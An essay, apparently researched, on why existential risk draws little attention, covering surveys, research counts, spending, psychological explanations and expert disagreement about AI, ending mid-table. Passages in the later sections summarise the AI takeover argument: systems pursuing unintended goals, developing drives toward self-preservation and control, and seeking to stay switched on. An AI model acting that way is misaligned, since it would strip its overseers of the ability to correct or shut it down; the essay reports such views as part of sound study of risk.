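# Why existential risk receives little attention: remoteness, difficulty, and who voices concern

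## What the claim is and how attention is measured

Existential risk is the risk that humanity will die out, or survive but permanently lose most of its prospects. Possible causes include nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroid strikes and advanced artificial intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the concept in a 2002 essay, and a small academic field has grown up around it. Writers on the subject often remark that few people raise it unprompted, even though almost nobody wants humanity to end.

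One explanation for why existential risk receives little attention has four parts: the risk is remote, it is hard to judge and to act on, a person who warns about it can lose standing, and the public takes up a worry only when prominent people voice it. This explanation assumes that attention is low. But "attention" covers several quantities that can change separately, and for some risks, some of them are not low.

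### Existential risk and global catastrophic risk

Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers any outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential" (quoted in *Endgame Philosophy*, a critical chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*). This includes extinction and also a collapse from which the survivors could never recover. Global catastrophic risk is a looser term for a risk of serious harm on a world scale, including harm from which humanity could recover. It has no single clear definition, according to *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research. The summary of the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which includes the economist Robin Hanson's *Catastrophe, social collapse, and human extinction* (2008), gives wars and plagues as examples that have already happened. Andrew Leigh, an Australian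 minister, used recovery to distinguish the two ideas in a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026). He argued that output and population rebound after an ordinary disaster, however large, whereas extinction leaves nobody to rebuild.

People easily confuse existential risk with extinction risk. Leigh, for example, gave the odds of extinction over the coming century as one in six, citing the philosopher Toby Ord. But Ord's estimate is for existential risk, which he defines more broadly as a threat to humanity's long-term potential, so it includes futures in which people survive.

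*Endgame Philosophy* argues that Bostrom's definition is far too strict, since it excludes genocide, the world wars and the Black Death on the ground that humanity as a whole survived them. The strictness of the definition also affects how attention is measured. A scientist who spends her career on influenza pays a great deal of attention to a global catastrophic risk but possibly none to an existential one, so any count of attention will be higher or lower depending on whether it includes people like her.

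### Five things that attention can mean

Concern is how worried people say they are when a question names the risk. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems people consider important, especially when they answer unprompted. Engagement is what people do about the issue, or say they would do, such as searching for it, signing something, giving money, or contacting a representative. Attention can also be measured by research effort and money, though both are harder to count than they sound.

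A person can score high on one of these and near zero on another. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) describes raising existential risk with senior politicians and civil servants. Their common reaction was "genuine deep concern" and a feeling that the greatest risks facing humanity were "above my pay grade". They had more power to act than almost anyone, but a survey of their concern would have been a very misleading guide to how they acted.

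### What people say in surveys

The most useful figures on which extinction risks come to mind are from a survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, it asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Respondents were given three blank spaces and no list of options. The researchers sorted the answers into categories with the help of a language model, checked the sorting by hand, and weighted the results to match the adult population.

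Climate change ranked first and AI far lower, about level with natural disasters such as storms and earthquakes (10%). The Existential Risk Observatory had earlier asked Americans and Dutch people a similar open question, and about 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch mentioned AI. A 2023 YouGov poll instead let Britons pick up to three causes from a list.

| Cause of extinction | Rethink Priorities, 2024: people wrote their own answers | YouGov, 2023: people picked from a list |
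|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear war | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

Most percentages should be lower in the right-hand column, because people who wrote their own answers nearly always gave three, while people who picked from the list seem to have chosen about two. The percentages for nuclear war and AI are higher instead. For nuclear war, this is probably because many people who wrote their own answers put only "war", which the researchers counted as a separate category. War and weapons of mass destruction together reached 75%. AI has no related category of that size, so more people seem to accept it as a possible cause of extinction when they see it on a list than think of it by themselves.

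This poll is a limited measure of salience because the question itself brought up extinction. The 58% thought of the climate when asked about the end of humanity, but the poll doesn't show whether any of them had otherwise thought about extinction that month. It also doesn't show how likely people considered each cause. In an earlier survey, Rethink Priorities asked Americans how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100. The most common answer was around 1%, but the median was about 15%. It is hard to believe that half of Americans take a 15% or greater chance of extinction as seriously as they would take a 15% chance of losing their house, so the answers probably don't reflect settled beliefs on which people would act.

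The better evidence on salience among all issues comes from a survey that the Seismic Foundation ran in June 2025, with about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that unprompted respondents ranked the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Yet they also report that about 60% of people, in various polls from 2023 on, express concern about humans losing control of AI.

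Engagement looked even weaker. Trippenbach and colleagues found that public searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through several widely reported events, including the 2023 statement on extinction risk from the Center for AI Safety and the summit at Bletchley Park. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides in which chatbots allegedly played a part. These findings warrant some caution because the paper argues that campaigners should talk about nearer harms, and low interest in extinction supports that argument. But the low ranking of AI agrees with earlier surveys by other researchers.

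The premise of low attention held for AI in mid-2025, in the sense that concern was widespread but salience was low. These polls all predate the public warnings that leaders and staff of AI companies gave in 2026, so they cannot show whether AI still ranks so low in the second half of that year.

Many people do think of nuclear war and pandemics as ways humanity could end, so in that sense the premise is mostly false for these risks. Around two in five Britons named each one unprompted in 2024. Asteroids are an intermediate case, named by one in four. These figures do not show that people consider extinction from these causes a pressing problem. War ranked above AI in the five-country survey, but people who call war an important problem usually mean a war that kills some people, and the survey cannot separate that worry from worry about the whole species. The evidence on these older risks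 also dates from 2023 to 2025, so it describes a recent baseline rather than the present month.

### Papers and money

The best-known figure on research effort comes from a half-joking comparison by Bostrom. In 2013 he reported that a search of Scopus, a database of academic publications, returned 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on "human extinction". He found it striking that academics gave so little attention to such an important subject.

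Others have since repeated the count. *Endgame Philosophy*, again using Scopus, reported 2,103 papers on dung beetles and 100 on human extinction in March 2020. Both totals had roughly doubled, so the ratio was still about twenty to one. The gap was much smaller in Google Scholar. A forum post, *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction*, used it in February 2019 to count results since 2018 and found 1,830 for dung beetles and 449 for "human extinction", a ratio of about four to one. Adding "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" to the search raised the second figure to 940 and lowered the ratio to about two to one.

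The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of words, which is the main objection in *Endgame Philosophy*. The same Scopus search found 7,166 papers on genocide, and the chapter points to a huge amount of research on particular dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and engineered bioweapons. In JSTOR, a database strong in the humanities and social sciences, "human extinction" returned 66,809 results. The search may well have matched the two words separately, since that number exceeds the 43,926 results for genocide, a far more established subject. The general objection doesn't depend on the JSTOR figure. Scholars write a great deal about things that could kill very large numbers of people, and much less under a heading that treats the end of humanity as one subject. A count of titles doesn't measure how much of the larger literature deals with the versions of those dangers that could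 kill everyone.

When Bostrom made his comparison, it was fair for the term he searched, but it is now out of date. *Democratising Risk*, a chapter on how the field should govern itself, describes existential risk studies as relatively small but considerably larger than it was ten years earlier.

The strongest evidence that existential risk receives little attention is how little is spent on it, although the figures are old. The office that supports the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty banning such weapons, had a budget of $1.4 million in 2019, while an average McDonald's restaurant cost $2.8 million to run. Around 2020, the world was spending billions of dollars to make AI systems more capable and tens of millions to make them safe. According to an often-repeated comparison, humanity spends less each year on preventing existential risk than on ice cream, a market of about $60 billion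 in 2018.

The ice-cream comparison counts only spending meant specifically to prevent the worst outcomes. It leaves out measures that lower the risk of extinction a little, such as a hospital network that can trace an outbreak or a hotline between two nuclear powers. The treaty budget is stronger evidence of neglect, since the whole purpose of the treaty is to prevent biological weapons.

### The four steps and what each predicts

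The explanation is easier to test as separate steps, because each one makes predictions that could fail.

1. The risk is remote. Extinction has never happened to humans, nobody can put a date on it, and its scale is beyond what anyone can picture. If this is why attention is low, people should think most readily of dangers that resemble something they remember, and attention should jump after a near miss and then fade.
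2. The risk is hard to judge and hard to act on. If so, there should be plenty of people who worry and do nothing, avoidance should grow with the apparent complexity of the problem, and a clear, feasible action should raise engagement even when concern stays the same.
3. Warning has a reputational cost. People should then admit to more worry in private than in public. The first to speak should be those with little to lose, and each warning should make the next one easier.
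4. The public depends on elite cues, meaning public signals from people whose position, expertise or fame gives their words unusual weight. Concern and salience should then rise after such people give warnings, and stay flat while they are silent.

These steps come from different writers. Bostrom's dung beetle comparison is evidence of neglect more than of any of its causes. Yudkowsky (2008) gave the fullest early account of remoteness in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*. He argued that people underestimate the risk of extinction because they have no extinction to remember, and that they barely respond to increases in the number of lives at stake. The British poll partly fits the point about memory. Pandemics and nuclear weapons, which have well-known precedents, both came far ahead of AI. But asteroids also came to mind almost three times as often as AI,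 though no living person has experienced an impact that threatened civilisation. Films don't explain this well, because AI has had *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. Perhaps knowing how the dinosaurs died out takes the place of a memory.

Ord's politicians were describing difficulty when they said the problem was above their pay grade. *Large scale problems, cognitive biases, and existential risk*, a forum post, offers some experimental support, reporting research in which people who knew little about a problem tended to avoid learning more. The larger and more complex the problem looked, the more they avoided it and the more they trusted government to deal with it. Even people and countries that understand the problem have a motive to wait for others to act, because safety from extinction benefits everyone, including those who did nothing to bring it about. The political scientist Daniel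 Drezner, in *Thinking about thinking about existential*, suggests that few interest groups form around such dangers when they seem decades away, and that the few rich people who do care therefore gain outsized influence over the debate.

*Psychology of x-risk*, a page by the campaign group PauseAI, states the reputational step plainly: politicians don't want to be caught saying something wrong about a technical subject, so they may avoid it altogether. The page also mentions lack of precedent and technical difficulty, making it one of the sources that come closest to the whole explanation. It adds that many people have predicted the end of the world and all of them have been wrong. Anyone with a new warning risks being associated with them.

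Rethink Priorities considered whether embarrassment might explain why AI did better on YouGov's list of options than in Rethink Priorities' own open-ended question. Respondents may have thought of AI but left it out for fear of looking silly, and seeing it listed would have reassured them that the answer was acceptable. The other possible explanation was that AI had not occurred to them. This seems more likely, because respondents were typing into an online form with nobody watching, so any fear of looking silly should have been weak.

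Yudkowsky and Hanson each supplied part of the idea that people take cues from elites. Yudkowsky suggested that people in an emergency look around to see whether anyone else is reacting while trying to appear calm themselves, so each person's calm reassures the others. The people they watch in his account are ordinary bystanders. Hanson adds the role of status. He distinguishes experts, who know the most about a topic, from elites, who have the highest standing, and holds that people tend to accept many important actions only when elites take them. If so, a warning from a little-known specialist should move the public less than the same warning from someone famous who knows less.

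The record up to 2025 is a problem for the simple version of this step. Authority figures had been warning about AI in prominent news coverage since the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, but Trippenbach and colleagues found little strong evidence that public interest in regulation had grown in response. A defender could reply that the signatories of those warnings were mostly experts, not elites in Hanson's sense. That may be right, but the defender would have to say in advance who counts as elite. Otherwise, any warning that failed to move the public could be dismissed as coming from the wrong sort of person, and the step would predict nothing.

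People may also pay little attention to the risk because they think it is small, an explanation that needs none of the four. Trippenbach and colleagues cite several surveys in which both experts and the public considered catastrophic outcomes from AI unlikely, and it is reasonable to spend little time on an unlikely event. By contrast, few people would argue against trying to deflect a large asteroid that was visibly on course for Earth. Americans' median estimate of 15%, if taken at face value, counts against this simpler explanation, while their most common estimate of 1% supports it. Even a 1% chance of extinction would justify far more effort than most people make, so a low estimate cannot fully explain the lack of attention unless people also fail to weigh it by what is at stake.

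It is useful to distinguish the steps because they imply different remedies. If people are quiet mainly because speaking out could hurt them and everyone is waiting for someone prominent to go first, a fairly small number of well-placed people could change public opinion quickly by speaking. If extinction is too remote to picture and too difficult to act on, those same people could speak for years and be widely believed, but most listeners would still return to everyday worries such as their jobs.

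## Remoteness in time, experience and scale

Psychologists and economists have proposed several ways the remoteness of extinction could affect how much people care about it. Some would make people care less about extinction, while others would only stop them from caring more about it than about a much smaller disaster.

### Distance and abstract thinking

The broadest of these ideas is construal level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman. Its central claim is that the more psychologically distant an event seems, the more abstractly people think about it. Psychological distance is how far an event seems from oneself, here and now. Their review, *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010), describes four kinds: distance in time, distance in space, social distance (the event happens to people unlike oneself) and hypothetical distance (the event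 is unlikely or imaginary).

A year before a friend's wedding, for example, a guest thinks of well-dressed people and the couple's love for each other. The day before, the same guest thinks about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony. Trope and Liberman suggest in *Temporal Construal* that people get into the habit of thinking abstractly about distant events because they usually learn the details only as an event approaches and can put off decisions until then. The habit then persists even when they already have the details and cannot put off the decision.

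On Trope and Liberman's theory, someone who hears that an engineered virus could end humanity later this century should think of "the end of humanity" rather than of a particular laboratory or their own family dying. The theory holds that distance weakens the influence of concrete details and strengthens the influence of abstract values, so it doesn't imply that this person will care less. In one of their examples, a person considers helping someone by giving a dollar to a homeless person in the New York subway late at night. They predict that the act will seem more attractive when it is further in the future, because the abstract idea of helping will then matter more than the details. Protecting humanity is a highly abstract and positive goal, so people should warmly approve of preventing extinction but lose enthusiasm when asked to write to a representative this evening. The theory therefore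 fits a public with high concern and low engagement, but it would not explain low concern.

The economist Robin Hanson turned the theory into a contrast between "near" and "far" thinking. In *Near-Far Summary*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that each far feature of an event brings other far features to mind. LessWrong's entry *near far thinking* lists "unlikely hypothetical global events" among the far features. If Hanson is right, people who learn that a danger is decades away will also tend to assume, without evidence, that it is improbable and will happen to somebody else. He also thinks that people are more idealistic and more hypocritical in far mode, so they may sincerely admire those who protect the distant future but do nothing to protect it themselves.

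Extinction is not remote in every way, though. Quist's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* summarises the journalist Bryan Walsh's point, in his book *End Times* (2019), that most existential catastrophes would first kill people alive today. Walsh makes an exception for climate change, because its worst effects would come after many of today's adults have died. The victims of the other risks would include oneself, so those risks are not socially distant.

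A more serious problem for the theory is that its basic effect almost disappeared in a large replication. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025) tested the effect on 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions, each of whom took part in one of four experiments. A questionnaire asked participants to choose between two descriptions of everyday activities. Locking a door, for example, could be "securing the house" or "putting a key in the lock". People who chose more descriptions that gave the activity's purpose, such as "securing the house", counted as thinking more abstractly.

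| Kind of distance | What people imagined | Effect of greater distance on abstraction, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Doing the activities tomorrow or next year | 0.08 |
| Space | Helping a friend move home, nearby or far away | 0.04 |
| Social | A person like or unlike themselves doing the activities | −0.27 |
| Likelihood | Helping a friend who had a 95% or a 5% chance of moving | 0.03 |

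The original experiment on time, published in 1998, found an effect of 0.92, and the original on space found 0.55. In the replication, people who imagined next year chose only 0.32 more abstract descriptions out of 19 than people who imagined tomorrow. Social distance seemed to make people less abstract, the opposite of the prediction, but this effect vanished when the researchers controlled for how positive the descriptions sounded, since the abstract ones sounded more positive. The median sample in earlier experiments was 70 people, whereas reliably detecting an effect as small as 0.08 would take nearly 5,000.

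The replication is limited because its participants were about 22 on average and next year is much closer than the end of the century. Calderon and colleagues also measured only how abstractly people thought, not whether distance changes what they care about or do. The questionnaire seems sensitive enough, since scores changed a great deal when researchers directly asked people to think abstractly. So there is little support for the claim that people neglect extinction because distance makes them think about it abstractly. If distance does lower concern, it probably does so in some other way.

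### How much a distant loss counts

Time discounting means giving a gain or loss less weight the further in the future it is. With a constant yearly rate *r*, a loss of size *L* that is *t* years away counts as *L*/(1 + *r*)^*t*. At 3% a year, a loss 50 years away counts for 1/1.03^50 of its size, or about 23%. At 5%, it counts for about 9%. If the same loss is a century away, it counts for about 5% at the 3% rate and less than 1% at the 5% rate.

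These are large reductions, but extinction is a very large loss. To someone who weighs all deaths equally apart from a 5% annual discount, the death of eight billion people in 50 years is as bad as the death of about 700 million today. Almost everyone would consider 700 million deaths an emergency, so discounting at these rates cannot by itself explain why people pay so little attention to extinction risk.

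People may also discount a loss like extinction less steeply than this. In the research that Trope and Liberman review, the value of an outcome tends to fall steeply at first and then more slowly. A simple formula with this shape is *L*/(1 + *kt*). If *k* is 0.05, a loss one year away counts for about 95% of its size, the same as with a constant rate of 5%. But a loss 50 years away still counts for about 29%, compared with 9% at the constant rate. People also discount losses less steeply than gains, and large sums less steeply than small ones. Dread can make a bad event seem worse while they wait for it. These findings suggest that people would discount extinction less than an ordinary reward. However, in much of this research, participants imagined gaining or losing money themselves, and they may discount the deaths of strangers, or of people not yet born, differently.

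The calculation also requires a date, and nobody knows when an extinction would happen. Ord estimates a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the coming century. If that risk were spread evenly, the chance would be about 0.18% in each year, including this one. Ord doesn't claim that it is spread evenly, but anyone who sets the whole danger aside as a far-future problem is assuming that hardly any of it falls in the next few years.

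### Why memory has no example to offer

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this the availability heuristic in 1973. It works fairly well for common events, because people have many memories of them.

Judging a risk by remembered examples is a heuristic that cannot work for extinction because, as Yudkowsky points out, an extinction leaves nobody to remember it. A species that had survived great risks by luck would have no more memory of extinction than one that had never been in danger. The lack of examples is therefore very weak evidence that the risk is low, but people who rely on the heuristic will take it as strong evidence. Walsh makes a related point, which Quist also reports, that people judge danger partly from emotional memories, and nobody has an emotional memory of humanity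 ending.

The wars and pandemics people remember are ones humanity survived. These memories could make a catastrophe seem likely but recovery seem certain. A person might then worry a lot about nuclear war without ever considering that humanity might not survive it.

Trippenbach and colleagues use availability to explain why searches for AI regulation rose after the news about chatbots and suicide. People, especially parents, can imagine one teenager's death more easily than an AI takeover. The explanation is plausible, but the searches don't establish it. The news also gave people evidence that a harm had occurred, and even without bias they could reasonably take a documented harm more seriously than a predicted one.

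### When larger numbers don't bring more concern

Scope neglect means valuing the prevention of a harm almost without regard to the harm's size. The standard example is a 1992 study by the economist William Desvousges and colleagues, who asked people how much they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. They told each person that the ponds killed either 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88 respectively.

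Multiplying the number of birds by 100 therefore raised the payment by only 10%, and the implied value of a bird fell from 4 cents to about a twentieth of a cent. Kahneman argues that people picture a single exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil, and decide how much to pay by how that picture makes them feel. The picture is the same whether there are 2,000 birds or 200,000. Other studies have found that payments rise roughly logarithmically with scale, so each tenfold increase in the harm adds about the same amount to the payment.

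Ord applies the idea to nuclear war in *The Precipice*. He argues that people treat any nuclear war as an utter disaster, so they fail to distinguish a war between countries with a handful of nuclear weapons from a war with thousands, which could kill a thousand times as many people and destroy humanity's future.

Scope neglect is a good explanation for why extinction doesn't get far more attention than lesser catastrophes, but a poor one for why it would get less. That would require concern to fall as the numbers grow, and people offered slightly more to save 200,000 birds than 2,000. The psychologist Paul Slovic did find such a decline in his work on psychic numbing: sympathy can begin to fade when people see two needy victims instead of one. Quist, following Walsh, extends this finding to disasters that threaten everyone.

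By contrast, the risk-communication specialist Peter Sandman thinks that, other things being equal, people are more likely to overreact to a rare catastrophe than to underreact. In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), he compares a hazard that kills 50 scattered people a year with one that has a one in ten chance of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 in the next decade. Both kill 50 people a year on average, but he expects the public to accept the scattered deaths and reject the danger to the neighbourhood. Catastrophes are also more exotic and memorable than everyday accidents, which is why people fear plane crashes more than car crashes.

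Slovic and Sandman could both be right, because Slovic studied sympathy for victims and Sandman is writing about fear and anger at a threat. Someone can feel little for a million strangers and still be frightened of whatever might kill them. Sandman's account seems to fit extinction better, since extinction also threatens the person being asked about it. But his account is an experienced practitioner's judgement, not the result of an experiment on extinction.

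### Three proposed barriers to warnings about AI

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people respond badly to messages about AI causing human extinction for three psychological reasons: they avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they struggle to engage with a danger unconnected to their own lives. Each claim draws on established research, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others, and most of it is not about warnings of extinction.

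The claim about death comes from terror management theory, according to which reminders of death cause anxiety and people protect themselves by clinging more tightly to their self-esteem and their view of the world. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that a message as blunt as "everyone dies" may catch people's attention and then make them dismiss it.

The theory's replication record is poor. In a well-known experiment published in 1994, Americans wrote about their own death or another topic, then judged essays that praised or criticised the United States. Those who had written about death favoured the patriotic essay more strongly. Many Labs 4, which repeated the experiment in many laboratories, found no such effect, even where the original researchers had advised on the procedure. Supporters of the theory replied that some of the laboratories had tested too few people. Either way, judging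 essays about one's country is very different from ignoring a warning about AI. The failed replication weakens the general theory, but it doesn't show that people are comfortable with messages about death.

Some people may avoid the subject because it frightens them. Sandman believes that during the Cold War many people underestimated the chance of nuclear war because they found it too awful to contemplate. He thinks they were in denial, and that their fear looked like apathy to others. Telling such people how serious the danger is would push them further into denial. This idea is very hard to test by asking people how worried they are, since those in denial and those who don't care will give the same answer.

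The evidence that people underestimate exponential growth is stronger. Something that doubles every year is about 1,000 times its original size after ten years. A person who sees it grow from one unit to two in the first year and expects it to keep adding one unit a year will predict only eleven units. Trippenbach and colleagues cite experiments going back to 1975, including a 2021 study in which even highly educated people who knew about the bias made the mistake. They argue that scenarios in which AI rapidly improves itself will therefore seem unrealistic to most readers.

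Underestimating exponential growth could explain why people expect powerful AI later than they should, if AI progress is exponential. It does not explain why asteroids receive little attention. People also may not need to understand the growth curve to fear AI, since many worry about losing control of machines without having a view on how fast the machines improve. Researchers could test the explanation by checking whether people who answer exponential growth problems correctly worry more about AI than otherwise similar people who get them wrong.

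The claim about personal connection is based on the self-reference effect, the tendency to remember information better after relating it to oneself. People may also care more about things they can relate to themselves, but better recall doesn't show that they do.

In a footnote, Trippenbach and colleagues credit *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, with influencing both opinion and policy, although a full nuclear war had never happened. They explain this awkward case by noting that viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that millions of people still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. This is a fair explanation of viewers' personal connection to the subject, but a weaker defence of the claim that death puts audiences off. The film showed death on an enormous scale and, by their own account, still mobilised people, so death alone cannot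 be enough to make an audience turn away. Existential risk did worst of all the themes in their own test of messages, but the test doesn't show which of the barriers was responsible, or whether any of them was.

### Climate change as a test

Researchers have studied the effects of remoteness most thoroughly for climate change. In *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) reviewed the evidence and found little support for campaigners' long-held assumption that people ignored climate change because it seemed far away.

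The first problem is that most people don't see climate change as distant. In most of the 27 opinion polls the review covered from around the world, the majority view was that climate change is happening now and nearby. The psychologist Ben Newell notes in UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023) that in 1997 almost half of American respondents already believed it had begun. People who saw it as more distant were not reliably less active, and in some studies they were more willing to act when they thought of its effects on faraway places. Attempts to make climate change feel closer also did little. The reviewers examined 30 such studies, and in those that showed people videos of either local or distant effects, the two groups had similar intentions afterwards.

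Some distance remains, at least in the United States. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) report in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* that about 40% of Americans see little or no effect of climate change on their own communities and expect little in the next 30 years. *Values interact with psychological distance and eco-anxiety to promote climate engagement* adds that people are more likely to expect harm to others than to themselves. This is compatible with the polls, because a person can believe both that climate change has arrived and that it will mostly hurt someone else. Sinclair and colleagues also cite studies in which people who saw climate change as a problem for others were less concerned about it and less supportive of climate policy. But many such findings are correlations, as *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior*, a study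 of hikers affected by wildfires, points out. People who are already worried about climate change may pay more attention to its effects nearby.

Experiments can settle the direction of cause, and the largest one had mixed results. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 ways of influencing people on 59,440 participants in 63 countries. Making climate change feel closer strengthened belief in it more than any other approach, but only by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Average belief was already about 86, so there was limited room for it to rise. Participants could also complete up to eight pages of a tedious number-checking task, each of which paid for planting a real tree. None of the 11 approaches increased the number of trees, and making climate change feel closer seemed to reduce it.

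That last result may be due to impatience, since the exercises that seemed to reduce tree planting were also the longest. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time spent, five of the exercises increased tree planting, but the one meant to make climate change feel closer was not among them.

*Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* views the same experiment more favourably. It notes that writing a letter to a member of a future generation, which could also count as reducing distance, was the most effective approach for raising support for climate policy. That reading is reasonable if the aim is to change beliefs or win support for a policy, but not if the aim is to increase effort, since letter-writing also seemed to reduce tree planting.

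Direct experience may raise concern more than messages do. The share of Australians who were "very concerned" about climate change rose from 24% in 2018 to 42% in 2022, and Newell thinks the rise was almost certainly linked to the bushfires of 2019–20. But he doubts that calling this a reduction in psychological distance adds to the explanation, because the fires killed people and destroyed homes, which is reason enough for more concern.

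Climate change is an imperfect stand-in for extinction. Most people can already see some of its effects, so the research provides little evidence about how people respond to a danger that seems distant. But it does show that people can come to see a danger as near and still do very little about it. If the same is true of extinction, campaigns that only make it feel closer will probably raise concern slightly and barely increase engagement.

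### Far off or merely unlikely

When people call a risk remote, they may mean that it lies far in the future or that it will probably never happen. Construal level theory makes the two hard to separate because it treats unlikelihood as another kind of distance. Discounting can also give them equal weight. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a certain loss 50 years from now counts about as much as a 9% chance of the same loss today. Researchers could not distinguish these two attitudes with a survey that measured only concern.

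A danger that is distant in time calls for a different response from one that is very unlikely. Ignoring a danger because it is 50 years away may be a serious mistake, especially if preventing it would take decades, but it is probably sensible to ignore one that good evidence gives a one-in-a-billion chance of happening.

Sandman describes a third person, who has no good evidence but reasons that a catastrophe bigger than any in history must be extremely unlikely, and then rounds "extremely unlikely" down to "impossible". On this account, a pandemic that would kill millions should worry people more than a likelier one that would kill thousands, but a pandemic that would kill billions may worry them least of all, because its size makes it hard to believe.

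Surveys could begin to separate these attitudes by asking how likely extinction is this century and when it would happen if it did. Answers such as "not yet", which some respondents give about AI, are ambiguous without the second question. A better test would be an experiment in which researchers told some people that a danger has a 10% chance of killing everyone within five years, and others that it has the same chance of doing so in a five-year period at the end of the century. Two more groups would hear the same dates with a chance of 0.1%. Concern should depend mainly on the date if remoteness in time is what matters, and mainly on the percentage if unlikelihood is. Real events rarely separate the two this clearly. The AI incidents of 2026, for example, could have made the danger seem both closer and more likely.

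The experiment could also test whether people round small chances down to zero. If they do, concern should stay fairly steady as the stated chance gets smaller, then drop suddenly, and below that point moving the date closer should make almost no difference. With ordinary discounting, concern should instead fall gradually as the date moves further away.

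## Difficulty of judging the risk and of acting on it

Someone who hears a warning of extinction has to decide whether it is right, and then whether anything is worth doing about it. We would expect most people to be unsure or unconvinced if the main difficulty is judging the risk, and many to see the danger but do nothing if it is acting on it.

### Why the risk is hard to judge

Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by counting asteroids and craters, but there are no past cases of AI takeover or of engineered pandemics that killed everyone, so people have to judge those risks by following an argument. For AI, the argument usually runs that companies will build systems more capable than people, that some of these systems will pursue goals nobody intended, and that people will fail to stop them. Because the probabilities of these steps multiply, a disagreement about each step becomes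 a proportionally much larger one about the overall risk. Someone who gives each step a 20% chance, assuming the earlier ones happen, should put the overall risk at 0.8%. At 50% a step it is 12.5%, and at 80% it is about 51%.

Track records don't help much in judging forecasts of extinction. Anyone can test a weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain by checking whether it rains on about a tenth of such days, but no similar test exists for a forecaster who gives a 10% chance of extinction.

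Many people would therefore turn to experts, who disagree widely. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, 1,321 of whom estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large estimates. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, notes that the estimates ranged from 0% to 100%.

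Some of this spread comes from differing definitions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from well-known figures, including 10–20% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and over 95% from Yudkowsky, but notes that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe more generally. Estimates also depend on who is asked. When people attending a public event on the subject at Harvard answered nearly the same question beforehand, their median was around 50%, ten times the AI researchers' median. They had chosen to attend, so they were probably already more worried than most people.

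Chatbots give more consistent answers. Kauk asked 241 language models the 2023 question and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement is weak evidence, though, because the models were probably trained on largely the same text, including reports of the researchers' survey.

### Why experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, to find the beliefs behind these numbers. Their answers fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool. They believed that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that would develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

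The two camps agreed on more than their rhetoric suggests. About 78% of the experts thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought those risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, since a person can think others exaggerate a danger and still want someone to work on it. The experts were divided on timing, with 42% agreeing that artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, was too far away to be worth worrying about.

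Many of them also didn't know the arguments well. Only 21% knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well. This is the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all, which understates their knowledge.)

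Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with this literature than from disagreement with it, but the evidence is fairly thin. Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation. The cause could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. In a small experiment, Field had each expert read one of four short passages, three of them warnings and one an ordinary news article about AI, and none changed opinions by a statistically clear amount. The passages took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people read one, so the experiment doesn't refute Field's explanation, but it does suggest that merely showing sceptics the argument won't persuade many of them.

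About 10% of the people Field contacted responded. Those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond, so the 78% figure could be too high.

In a larger study, experts divided their concern among many dangers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi study with 272 experts in late 2025. In this method, experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds and can revise them after seeing one another's reasoning. When asked to pick the three risks that most concerned them from a list of 24, the experts differed so much that no risk was chosen by much more than a quarter of them.

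| Risk | Experts who put it in their top three |
|---|---|
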